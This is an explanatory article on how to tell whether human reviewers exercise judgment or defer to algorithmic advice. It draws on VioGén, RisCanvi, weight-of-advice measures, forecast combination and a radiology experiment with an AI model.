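# First Judgments and Weight of Advice: Telling a Reviewer's Agreement with an Algorithm from Deference to It

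## Why does a high agreement rate not show that a reviewer exercised judgment?

In many decisions about people, software produces a score or a recommendation and a person decides what to do with it. Police officers see an estimate of whether a violent partner will attack again, prison staff see an estimate of whether an inmate will reoffend, and radiologists see marks on an image where a tumor may be. The person who makes or confirms the decision is the reviewer. Advice is whatever the software shows the reviewer, such as a number, a category or a recommended action. (Psychologists who study advice call the reviewer the judge, and radiologists say reader.) Legislators and policy bodies generally want the reviewer to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

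One way to check on the safeguard is to measure the agreement rate, which is how often the reviewer's final decision matches the advice. A reviewer could reach a rate of 95% whether they studied every case or none, so a high rate is not safe evidence of either rubber-stamping or good software.

### The risk score in Spanish police stations

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer interviews her and fills in a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers to produce a risk level that helps determine her protection. Women rated near the top of the scale get patrols and monitoring of the aggressor, while those near the bottom get mostly follow-up calls. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (New York Times, 2024) reconstructs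 the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police outside Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through 35 questions and the software rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her.

The officer might have reached the same conclusion without the score. According to a police report that the newspaper saw, Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home, and an officer with only that interview to go on might also have rated the danger low. Or the officer may have been uneasy but relied on the software's rating, in which case the entry on the file would be the same.

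The same difficulty affects the statistics. Officials told the newspaper that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022), by an organization that audits algorithms, takes the same figure from a 2014 study and concludes that officers were delegating their agency to the system. That may be right, but the 95% figure doesn't establish it. Under the rules that Eticas describes, an officer could raise the score but not lower it, so an officer who thought it too high had no way to record this and was counted as agreeing. The officer also supplied the answers behind the score. If she believed the threats were escalating, she ticked the box for escalation and the score went up, so some of the agreement was with her own judgment.

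Eticas has better evidence elsewhere in the audit. It cites an observation that officers relied more on the scores after the pandemic increased their workload. An officer's workload does not affect how dangerous a particular man is, so this increase suggests that officers were letting the software decide, unless the mix of cases also changed, which it may have.

In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul of VioGén that removed the "no risk" label and required officers to enter more information. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported that the ministry was preparing a further police protocol. The changes that The New York Times listed in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) did not include a step in which officers write down their own rating before they see the score.

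VioGén is fairly typical in this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence in public-sector systems, in which the software displays its assessment and the official then validates or modifies it. Officials never state a judgment of their own. The paper's example is RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8% of the time. The paper compares this with the system's positive predictive value of 18%, meaning that fewer than two in ten of the inmates rated high-risk go on to reoffend. The low value makes the agreement look worse, but it is weak evidence of deference, because it describes only the high-risk ratings and officials working alone might do no better on the same inmates.

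### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

None of these figures includes the decision the reviewer would have made alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A reviewer who ends up agreeing with correct advice may have recognized that it was correct or may have already held the same view, and without an initial decision nobody can tell which.

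Their remedy comes from psychology, where researchers have long studied advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. It has three steps:

1. The reviewer examines the case and records a first judgment.
2. The advice appears.
3. The reviewer records a final judgment, free to keep the first one or revise it.

Any change between the first and third steps is now visible. For numerical estimates, researchers divide the change by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, and call the result the weight of advice. For yes-or-no decisions, they measure how often reviewers who first disagreed with the advice switch to it, which is called the switch rate. This procedure is close to standard in laboratories. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had participants decide before the advice appeared. Ujué Agudo,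 the RisCanvi paper's lead author, recommended the same order when The New York Times asked about VioGén.

To see what the extra step adds, take two reviewers who each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the help of the same algorithm.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment matched the advice | 900 | 600 |
| First judgment differed from the advice | 100 | 400 |
| Switched to the advice | 20 | 320 |
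| Kept the first judgment | 80 | 80 |
| Final agreement with the advice | 920 | 920 |
| Switch rate | 20% | 80% |

An auditor who saw only the final decisions could not tell employees A and B apart, because each agreed with the algorithm 920 times and overrode it 80 times. If we take their first judgments at face value, A would, without the advice, have reached 900 of the 920 answers that matched the algorithm's. B would have reached 600, and gave the other 320, about 35% of the matching answers, because of the advice.

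*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own judgment. On that definition, A's reliance is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, and the agreement rate of 0.92 is not part of the calculation.

### Why Reviewer B may be right to switch

It is tempting to conclude that A thinks and B obeys. That would be premature, because nothing so far says who was right.

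Suppose that B and the algorithm were both right in 550 of the 600 cases where they started out in agreement, and that the algorithm was right in 300 of the 400 disagreements. Since these are yes-or-no decisions, B was right in the other 100. The algorithm alone would then score 850 out of 1,000, and B alone would score 650. Now suppose B switches in 320 of the disagreements with no idea which ones are the algorithm's mistakes. On average, three quarters of the switches (240) are correct, and so are a quarter of the 80 cases where B holds firm (20). B finishes with 550 + 240 + 20 = 810 correct decisions, 160 more than B would have managed alone. B would have scored 850 by switching every time, so on these numbers B, if anything, switched too rarely.

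If the algorithm were instead right in only 100 of the 400 disagreements, B alone would score 850, and the same 320 switches would lower the total to 690. Every entry in B's column of the table would stay the same.

So a high switch rate is excessive only relative to some standard. Guo and colleagues use the rate that a rational decision-maker would choose when faced with the same pairs of recommendations. A person over-relies by exceeding that rate, which may itself be high. The researchers add that a gap between the two rates does no harm when neither the person nor the AI has useful information about the case, because every level of reliance then gives equally poor results.

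A switch that turned out wrong also doesn't prove that switching was a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates grading by outcome, where following the AI is appropriate only if its recommendation proves correct, from grading by strategy, where it is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person. When deciding, B can in principle know the expected performance but not the outcome. Whether always following the algorithm is a good strategy depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are random and nobody can spot them, people perform best by always following the algorithm when it is better than they are on average, and never following it when it is worse. If the errors have a pattern that a person can learn to recognize, B should examine each case.

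Raees and Papangelis are less forgiving. They argue that people who adopt everything a more accurate system suggests may well perform better, but are merely complying, so their reliance isn't appropriate. The disagreement is about what B is for. If an agency only wants more correct decisions, it should be pleased with an employee who follows the better source. But if it employs a reviewer to catch the algorithm's errors, it gets nothing from one who always complies, however sensible complying may be for the reviewer.

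### Deference, justified agreement and two kinds of anchor

*Deference* is adopting the advice because the algorithm gave it, whatever the reviewer's own assessment of the case. *Justified agreement* is agreement supported by the reviewer's own evidence or by the advisor's known accuracy. The two can overlap. If B knows that an algorithm is right in three disagreements out of four, B can defer to it and be justified in doing so. Agudo and colleagues point out that RisCanvi does not display its predictive accuracy to the officials who use it. Those officials probably don't know how accurate it is, so they could not cite its accuracy as a reason for agreeing, even if that accuracy were excellent.

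*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. For example, an officer who has a neighbor's statement about escalating threats might still leave a low score unchanged because it came from the computer. Unlike deference, automation bias is an error by definition.

*Anchoring* is the influence of a value seen or stated earlier on a later judgment, beyond what the information in that value warrants. It doesn't require any trust in machines. An officer who would have put the risk at 60 on a scale of 100 might see a score of 20 and settle on 40. This is anchoring only if the officer gave the score more weight than it deserved. Moving halfway is reasonable if the score was about as informative as the officer's own impression, but it is too far if the software had missed half the facts.

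In the usual public-sector sequence, the algorithm's output is the anchor because the reviewer sees it first. Asking for a first judgment before showing the output keeps it from influencing that judgment, but creates a second possible anchor, the reviewer's own answer. Before their experiment on diagnosing diseases, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that participants might avoid changing an initial answer because changing it takes more mental effort than keeping it. This was a hypothesis about motives, and the same reluctance could have other causes. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that Reviewer A exercised judgment in the 80 cases in which A held firm. Those cases may reflect sound judgment or attachment to an answer A had already written down.

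### When the first judgment already matches the advice

In 900 of A's cases and 600 of B's, the first judgment and the advice coincided. Those cases contain no evidence about reliance. If the reviewer first says "low risk", the algorithm agrees, and the reviewer's final answer is "low risk", the reviewer may have relied on the advice or ignored it, and the entries would be the same. von Felten and colleagues therefore don't count such cases as reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues exclude them from their measure. They also exclude the unusual case in which a reviewer abandons an answer that the advice has just confirmed, since it is hard to call that reliance on either the advice or the reviewer's own judgment.

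The more closely a reviewer's own judgments match the algorithm's, the less anyone can learn about how that reviewer treats the algorithm. A's switch rate comes from 100 cases and B's from 400, so A's margin of sampling error is about twice as wide.

If an officer judges a case before seeing the algorithm's rating, a match rules out the algorithm as the source of the answer, but it doesn't show that the officer gave the case any thought. According to The New York Times, about 85% of the active cases in VioGén in November 2024 were rated as little risk. An officer who wrote "little risk" on every one of those files, without opening them or seeing the software's ratings, would have matched the software about 85% of the time.

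The advice may still affect the reviewer in these cases. A reviewer who was barely persuaded that the risk was low may feel certain after seeing a low score, and stop asking questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on AI advisors, cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. Identical yes-or-no answers before and after the advice would not reveal either change. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also asked participants how confident they were. Confidence ratings before and after the advice would at least reveal the change in confidence.

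## How is the weight of advice calculated, and where does the number mislead?

A switch rate suits yes-or-no decisions. But many algorithms give a number, such as a risk score or a sales forecast, and a reviewer can move part of the way toward it. The weight of advice (WOA) measures how far the reviewer moves.

### The formula

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system in 1995, to study the effect of advice apart from the social interaction that usually surrounds it. Two years later Harvey and Fischer asked people for numerical estimates before and after advice, and measured the movement with this formula:

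WOA = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Someone who first guessed 150 and then settled on 155 would have moved 5 pounds out of a possible 13, for a WOA of 5/13, or 0.38. Put another way, the final guess is a weighted average, with 38% of the weight on the advice and 62% on the first guess. Other final guesses would give these values:

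| Final guess | WOA | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | None |
| 156.5 | 0.5 | Halfway, so the advice and the first guess count equally |
| 163 | 1 | All the way to the advice |
| 147 | −0.23 | Away from the advice |
| 170 | 1.54 | Past the advice |

The cases in the last two rows are rare. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more than 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice. A person who moves away from the advice may distrust its source or may have had second thoughts. A person who overshoots may take the advice as a hint that the truth lies further in the same direction.

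The formula has variants that are easy to confuse. Some researchers report the weight people put on their own judgment, which is 1 minus the WOA, so a high value means the advice had little influence. Others use absolute distances in the formula, so someone who goes from 150 down to 145 after seeing 163 also scores 0.38, despite moving away from the advice.

### What weights do people usually give?

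Harvey and Fischer's participants moved only about 20% to 30% of the way from their first judgment toward the advice. In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people could tell good advice from poor but gave both less weight than their own opinions. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting.

Yaniv asked 30 students to date historical events, then let them revise their answers after seeing another student's guess. A student who dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, saw a guess of 1830 and revised to 1890 would have moved 15 of the 75 years toward the advice, a WOA of 0.2. The mean WOA was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. They had little reason to favor their own first answers, which were off by 56 years on average, compared with about 50 for their advisors' answers.

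Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but see only the advisor's number. This fits his finding that the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half gave it 0.33. He doubted that commitment to the first answer was the cause, because the students answered privately on a computer, earned money for accuracy and didn't have to justify their answers. Commitment may matter more for a police officer whose first rating goes into a case file.

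Early studies of human advice commonly found a mean WOA of 0.2 to 0.3. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a higher average of 0.39. The average was 0.32 for advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 for those with a neutral description and 0.48 for those whose description suggested good advice. Expert advisors can't explain the whole difference from the early studies, because the average was 0.37 even for advisors with a neutral description. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights may be missing from the published literature, in which case the true average is somewhat below 0.39.

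The description of the advisor matters when the advisor is an algorithm, too. Logg and colleagues gave everyone in an experiment the same advice and changed only its label. These are the mean weights:

| Task | Labeled as an algorithm's | Labeled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions on the Billboard chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how attractive one person will find another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
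| Guess the man's weight, with new participants | 0.50 | 0.35 |

They named this pattern algorithm appreciation. But when they asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction task, the researchers on average expected people to give the algorithm less weight. Earlier work had made "algorithm aversion" a familiar idea, although the best-known experiments on it showed only that people turn away from an algorithm after watching it make mistakes.

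The first row is especially useful for telling deference from justified agreement, because the number was the same under both labels and the descriptions were nearly equivalent. One said that an algorithm had run calculations on earlier participants' estimates, and the other said that the figure was those participants' average. Neither gave a better reason to trust the number, so the extra 0.15 looks like deference to the word "algorithm". This deference did no harm, because the man weighed 164 pounds and the advice was nearly perfect, so people who moved further toward it generally did better. The last row is harder to interpret, because the human advisor there was a single participant, and people may reasonably trust an algorithm more than one stranger.

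The other 0.30, the weight people gave the number without the label, is harder to interpret because WOA doesn't show how much of it came from thinking again about the photograph and how much from trusting a crowd.

### When the advice is close to the first judgment

If the advice equals the first judgment, the denominator is zero and the WOA is undefined. Researchers have to leave these cases out, just as they leave initial agreements out of a switch rate.

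Near-agreement is more troublesome than exact agreement because it does produce a number. Suppose the first guess is 150 pounds and the advice is 152. Each pound of movement now changes the WOA by 0.5, compared with 0.08 when the advice was 163. Many people also think in round numbers. A participant who answers only in multiples of five can stay at 150 for a WOA of 0, go up to 155 for 2.5, or drop to 145 for −2.5, but can't produce any value from 0.1 to 1.

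A few such cases can distort an average. If a reviewer moves 30% of the way toward the advice in nine cases and scores −2.5 in the tenth case, the mean is 0.02, and it looks as if the reviewer ignores advice altogether.

Researchers have two usual remedies. One is truncation, recording every value below 0 as 0 and every value above 1 as 1. In the example, this raises the mean to 0.27, which describes the reviewer much better. But truncation also records someone who moved away from the advice as having ignored it, and someone who overshot the advice as having copied it. The second error is awkward in a study of deference, because a WOA of exactly 1 looks most like deference.

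The other remedy is to drop cases in which the gap is below some minimum. This tends to raise the average, because people often keep their first judgment when the advice is close to it, so the dropped cases include many zeros.

These choices don't always change the result much. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran an online game in which 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They tried several minimum gaps between the first forecast and the advice, from anything above zero up to ten units, with and without truncation. The mean weight stayed at 0.38 or 0.39 for one AI advisor, at 0.41 for another, and between 0.42 and 0.45 for a human expert. The wide scale probably contributed to this stability. Forecasts could run up to 1,000 and first forecasts missed by about 69 on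 average, so very few were within five units of the advice.

A coarse risk scale, by contrast, limits the values WOA can take. If officers rate danger from 1 to 5 and the software disagrees by one level, an officer can only keep the first rating, adopt the software's, or choose one above or below both. The WOA is then always a whole number, and an analyst learns no more from it than from a yes-or-no decision.

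### How the weight changes with distance

Even with the closest cases removed, WOA depends on how far the advice is from the reviewer's first judgment. In one of Yaniv's experiments, the better-informed students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. He compared this to attitude change, where people discredit a message too far from what they already believe.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, suspected that this pattern was incomplete. Yaniv had sorted advice into only three groups (near, intermediate and far), which was too coarse to show what happens at very short distances. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. The students believed that their advisor had ranked seventh out of 100 earlier participants, but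 a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%.

The weight was low for the nearest advice, rose steeply as the gap grew, and then slowly declined. The equation Schultze and colleagues fitted gives a weight of about 0.14 when the advice differs from the first estimate by 5% and about 0.3 when it differs by 20%. When the advice was closest, the students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time. Schultze and colleagues suggest that each person has a range within which two numbers are practically the same. If you think two cities are 1,000 kilometers apart and an advisor says 1,050, you may feel that the advisor has agreed with you.

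The students' confidence supports this reading. After seeing advice close to their own answers, they hardly changed those answers but became surer of them. This effect disappeared once the gap reached about 35% to 40%. So advice can influence someone even when the WOA is 0, just as it can when a yes-or-no answer stays the same.

Comparing mean WOA between groups is risky when the gap between first ratings and advice differs from one group to the other. If a ministry retrains its software and the new scores land closer to the officers' first ratings, more cases fall into the range where people don't bother to adjust, and the mean WOA may drop even if no officer has become more skeptical. The same could happen when experienced officers are compared with beginners, if the experienced ones start out nearer to the software's scores. Anyone comparing two mean weights should first check that the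 gaps were similar.

### Three kinds of behavior behind one average

Suppose Reviewer C moves 30% of the way toward the advice in every case, while Reviewer D ignores the advice in seven cases out of ten and copies it in the other three. Both have a mean WOA of 0.3. If the algorithm makes a gross error and gives a score 50 points away from both reviewers' first scores, C moves 15 points and D moves either 0 or 50. The mean WOA doesn't show that D ever copies the advice.

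Real data resemble D's more than one might expect. Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that WOA values typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Some people mostly choose between their own answer and the advisor's, while others average the two. In Yaniv's dating experiment, where the mean was 0.27, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or less and 22% were 0.7 or more. A low mean may therefore reflect many refusals rather than a general habit of making small adjustments.

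Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that treats these as separate decisions. In the first stage the reviewer declines the advice (WOA of 0), adopts it (WOA of 1) or decides to compromise. Only a reviewer who compromises reaches the second stage and settles on a weight between 0 and 1. The mean WOA is then

mean WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × mean weight when compromising

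For example, a reviewer who declines the advice half the time, adopts it 10% of the time and otherwise moves halfway toward it on average has a mean WOA of 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30. The model estimates the three-way choice with a multinomial logistic regression and the weight with a separate beta regression, which handles quantities between 0 and 1. A feature of the situation, such as distance or the advisor's label, can therefore affect one stage without affecting the other.

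Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed older experiments this way. In Schultze and colleagues' data, the low weight on nearby advice came from the first stage, where people declined it. Egocentric discounting came from the second stage, where people who compromised stayed closer to their own answer. In Logg and colleagues' data, algorithm appreciation came from the first stage. The algorithm label changed what people chose to do with the advice, but didn't make those who compromised move further toward it. If that holds in general, a higher mean WOA for an algorithm is more worrying than it looks, because it may come from more outright copying.

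Copying seems fairly uncommon. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that people most often compromised with the advice and relatively rarely adopted it in full. The studies varied a great deal, though, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

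Adopting a score does not necessarily mean deferring to it. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort choice and averaging as a high-effort one, but three numbers per case are weak evidence of effort. A reviewer can average their own score with the algorithm's out of habit, or adopt the algorithm's score in full after checking the file for an hour.

### Regression weights

Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, object to the ratio itself. The first judgment and the advice are inputs to the reviewer's thinking and the final judgment is its product, but the ratio mixes them together in one quantity. They would rather treat the final judgment as the thing to explain:

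final judgment = w × advice + (1 − w) × first judgment + error

The analyst estimates the weight w from many cases at once. In a mixed-effects version, w can vary by person and by task around an overall average. A case with no gap between the first judgment and the advice contributes no information about w, so it doesn't cause a division by zero, and a tiny gap can't produce an enormous value. If there are two advisors, the analyst adds a second weight, which the simple ratio can't include.

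The choice of method can change what an experiment appears to show. In the last experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made the experts less accurate. Rebholz (2023) reanalyzed the experiment with regression weights and found that lay people favored the algorithm over a human advisor, while experts gave the two about the same weight. Himmelstein and Budescu used their two-stage model and found that both groups were more likely to adopt advice from an algorithm. Both findings could be right, because experts might copy an algorithm more often than a person but make smaller adjustments when they compromise with it, and the average would hide this.

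The city manager game allows a cleaner comparison because Liu and Sinchaisri calculated both measures from the same rounds. The game had three advisors: an "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) and a human expert. All three were only labels on numbers the researchers had set in advance.

| Advisor | Mean WOA | Regression weight (95% interval) |
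|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) |

By the first measure, participants gave the enterprise AI the least weight of the three, and by the second they gave it the most. Neither ranking is solid. The intervals overlap heavily, the differences between the mean WOAs could easily be chance, and each advisor appeared with different forecasting tasks. This experiment therefore neither confirms algorithm appreciation nor counts much against it. (The program of the conference session where Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis lists another recent study, of algorithmic and mixed human-algorithm advice, which did find appreciation.)

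The difference between 0.38 and 0.65 for the same advisor is much larger, because the two methods count the rounds differently. The mean WOA gives every participant the same influence, whatever the size of the gaps they faced. The regression weight is also an average of the individual WOAs, but it counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap. If a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away and, in the next round, moves 70% of the way toward advice that is 50 units away, the mean WOA is (0 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.35, while the regression weight is (100 × 0 + 2,500 × 0.7) / 2,600 = 0.67. On the whole, Liu and Sinchaisri's participants must also have moved a larger share of the distance when the gap was wide.

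The higher figure is arguably more important for someone who oversees reviewers. A faulty algorithm can distort a final score most when the disagreement is large, and a mean of 0.38 would overstate how firmly people kept to their first judgments in those cases. But the squaring also lets a few extreme rounds dominate the result, which may partly explain why the intervals are so wide. It seems safest to report both figures, along with how often reviewers declined the advice and how often they adopted it outright.

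In the rounds where participants saw both AI recommendations, the regression gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to the participant's own first forecast. The two AIs together had nearly twice the weight of the participant's forecast, although neither alone had much more. These weights describe the whole group, because each participant saw each advisor alone in only two rounds, too few for Liu and Sinchaisri to estimate individual weights. A supervisor who wanted to know how one officer treats the software would need many more cases from that officer.

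## How much weight does an algorithm's advice deserve?

Even a supervisor with enough cases to estimate an officer's WOA precisely would not know whether the officer was giving the software the right weight. A weight of 0.3 is too low if the software is far more accurate than the officer and too high if it is far less accurate. To judge whether the weight is right, the supervisor needs to know how large the officer's and the software's errors are and how often they make the same ones.

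### The weight that minimizes error

Suppose a city employee forecasts how many people will apply for a grant, then sees an algorithm's forecast. Suppose also that both are unbiased, meaning neither tends to be too high or too low. Let sJ be the spread (standard deviation) of the employee's errors, sA the spread of the algorithm's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. If r is 0, knowing one error doesn't help predict the other. If r is positive, the employee and the algorithm tend to miss in the same direction on the same cases.

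If the employee gives the advice a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the algorithm's. The expected square of that error is

(1 − w)² sJ² + w² sA² + 2w(1 − w) r sJ sA

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (sJ² − r sJ sA) / (sJ² + sA² − 2 r sJ sA)

Bates and Granger worked out this approach for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field they started.

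Now let sJ = 10 and sA = 5. With independent errors, the best weight is 100/125 = 0.8. With r = 0.5, it is (100 − 25)/(125 − 50) = 1, so the employee's own forecast adds nothing and she should copy the algorithm.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the advice | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 20 |

For comparison, the employee alone has an expected squared error of 100 and the algorithm alone has 25.

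The last row is correct, although it looks like a mistake. If the employee forecasts 100 applications, the algorithm forecasts 90, and they usually err in the same direction, then probably both forecasts are too high and hers is further off. The best final forecast is about 87, which goes past the algorithm's advice, but truncation would record it as copying that advice.

If the two spreads are swapped, so that the employee is more accurate than the algorithm, the best weight falls to 0.2 with independent errors and to 0 with r = 0.5. If the spreads are equal, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1. The weights of 0.2 to 0.3 in the early advice studies would therefore have been about right for people whose errors were half the size of their advisors'. Yaniv's students made slightly larger errors than their advisors, so their accuracy did not justify such low weights.

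Independent errors are rare because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information. VioGén is an extreme case, since the officer's answers produce the score. If a woman plays down the threats because she wants to go home, the officer's impression of the risk and the software's score will both be too low. When errors overlap this much, agreement between the officer and the software is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

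### What bias and private information change

Suppose the algorithm's forecasts are always 10 too high, and the employee knows it. She forecasts 40 and the algorithm forecasts 70, which she corrects to 60. If their errors are independent, she should move 80% of the way from 40 to 60 and settle on 56. Her WOA, calculated from the 70 on the screen, is 16/30, or 0.53, so she appears to underweight the advice even though she used it correctly.

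If she can't correct the bias, the advice deserves less weight. Its expected squared error is 25 + 100 = 125, and the best weight drops to 100/225, or 0.44. An analyst with records of past outcomes can remove a constant bias by regressing the outcomes on both forecasts with a constant term. Granger and Ramanathan proposed this in 1984, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the resulting combination as unbiased.

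Private information matters more for human oversight. The spreads in the formula are averages over many cases, but a reviewer sometimes knows something about a particular case that the algorithm doesn't. If the employee hears that the city has extended the deadline, the spread of her error on that forecast may fall from 10 to 2.5. Even if the algorithm's spread stays at 5, its advice deserves a weight of only 0.2.

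If one case in ten is like this, her mean WOA should be 0.74. A colleague who ignored the information about the deadline and gave the advice a weight of 0.74 in every case would have the right mean but the wrong individual weights.

### Averaging, choosing and rough weighting

Few reviewers will calculate a weight. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared the simpler strategies of averaging the two estimates and choosing the one that seems better.

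Averaging works because errors cancel when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If 60 people apply, forecasts of 50 and 80 miss by 10 and 20, while their average, 65, misses by 5. If both forecasts are too high, say 70 and 80, their average, 75, misses by 15, the same as the average miss from picking one of them at random.

In Soll and Larrick's model, whether it is better to average two judgments or choose one depends on how much the two parties differ in ability, how likely the reviewer is to recognize who is better, and how much the parties' information overlaps. Averaging works better in most situations, but choosing works better when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, especially if both parties share a bias that averaging can't cancel.

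In the grant example with independent errors, the expected squared error is 25 for the algorithm alone, 31 for averaging, and 100 for the employee's own forecast. If she sometimes chooses her own forecast but can't tell when it is likely to be more accurate, choosing one source beats averaging only if she picks the algorithm more than about 92% of the time.

Weighting can tolerate some error in the weight. In this example, any weight between 0.6 and 1 beats both averaging and always choosing the algorithm. If the employee thought the algorithm's errors had a spread of 8 instead of 5, she would give it a weight of 0.61 and still do better than with either alternative. Rough weighting can do worse than averaging when the two parties are nearly equal and the reviewer believes otherwise. If the algorithm's spread were really 9 and she thought it was 5, her weight of 0.8 would produce an expected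 squared error of 56, compared with 45 for averaging. So it makes sense to average rather than weight unless one source is clearly better.

A reviewer who gave the advice a weight of 0.39, the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, would have an error of 41 in the original example. That is much lower than 100 but about twice the minimum.

Soll and Larrick found that people chose one estimate in nearly half of all cases and averaged in only about a fifth. One reason may be that people underestimate the benefit of averaging. In the experiments reported in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006), people often thought that averaging two estimates would be no more accurate than picking one at random. The mistake was less common when the experimenters made it easier to see that the two estimates lay on opposite sides of the truth.

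### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals weight an algorithm's advice. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

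The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Its only input was the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about the model's accuracy, looked at 50 X-rays alongside its output and had to pass a comprehension test.

Because radiologists differ greatly in skill, the researchers wanted to compare each one with themselves. They used three designs:

| Radiologists | Procedure |
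|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it |

The two-week gaps were meant to let radiologists forget the earlier reading. The gaps seem to have worked, because readings shifted toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when it had appeared only in an earlier session.

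Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case, and counted a finding as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists. The main results held under several other ways of setting this standard.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists evidently had useful information that the AI did not, and statistically combining their unaided probabilities with the AI's gave more accurate predictions than the AI alone.

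The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a finding a probability near zero and hurt when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were already confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities exactly as much as the evidence warrants. A Bayesian starts with the odds based on their own reading and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the AI's prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent, among patients who look alike to that radiologist. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, to which the researchers added two weights:

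log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

A Bayesian has b = 1 and d = 1. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 4. A Bayesian would raise the probability to 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it to only about 30%.

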